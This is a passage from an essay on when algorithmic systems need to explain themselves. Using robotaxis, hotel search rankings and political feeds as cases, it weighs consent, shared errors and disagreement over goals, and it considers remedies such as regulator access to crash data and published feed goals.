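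Consent matters because a patient can accept an unexplained treatment for her own benefit, while many people affected by software have made no such choice. Lazar adds that agreeing to a company's terms means little when a person has no reasonable alternative or when the harms fall on others. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that consent is not a one-time transaction, especially when companies use data for new purposes. On their view, a person who has clicked "agree" can still have a right to an explanation later.

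People also have to agree on what counts as a good result. The table applies these considerations to a robotaxi, a hotel's position in search results and political posts in a feed.

| | Robotaxi | Hotel in search results | Political posts in a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people measure the outcome? | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | Partly, by asking raters which results are useful | Partly, through experiments |
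| Can one error affect many people? | Yes, because the cars share software | Yes, if most people use the same search engine | Yes, if the feed has many users |
| Did those affected consent? | Passengers did, pedestrians didn't | Searchers did, but the owner has little choice | Users did in a limited sense, other voters didn't |
| Do people agree on the goal? | Mostly | Partly | No |

The argument from results is strongest for robotaxis. Nearly everyone wants fewer injuries, and Waymo's record shows a large reduction on the streets where it has driven. Errors shared across the fleet are a reason to add limits and expand slowly. Because pedestrians haven't consented to the risk, a public authority should judge it on their behalf. To do this, the authority needs the company's crash and mileage data, but not a model whose workings it can understand. Good results on these streets don't justify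 using the cars in snow without new evidence.

Suppose a hotel falls from third place to ninth in a search engine's results and loses half its bookings. The new order may suit travellers better, but the owner can't tell from that whether her hotel's new rank is a mistake. If most of her guests find her through that one search engine, she can't realistically avoid it, so Vredenburgh's argument has some force. If there were several popular search engines with different rankings, each one's decisions would matter less, and she would have less need for an explanation.

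Readable signals could also help an engineer see that the hotel's quality score fell after the software confused it with another business. The company could then correct the mistake and tell the owner. It could give an independent reviewer the details that advertisers might exploit. The owner would have a way to challenge an error, though she would not be guaranteed third place.

People disagree about what counts as a good result for a feed. Suppose one ranking makes people spend 5% more time on a service, while another makes them feel two points warmer, on a 100-point scale, towards supporters of the other party. An experiment can measure both effects but can't show which matters more. A fully readable model wouldn't settle the question either, because people could understand how it worked and still object to its goal.

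For feeds, Lazar's question about who has the right to choose the goal matters more than how well anyone can explain the model. A company can publish its goals, let outsiders test the effects and offer users a feed that doesn't predict their reactions. These steps give users more control over their own feeds, but users can't opt out of the effects that other people's feeds may have on an election.
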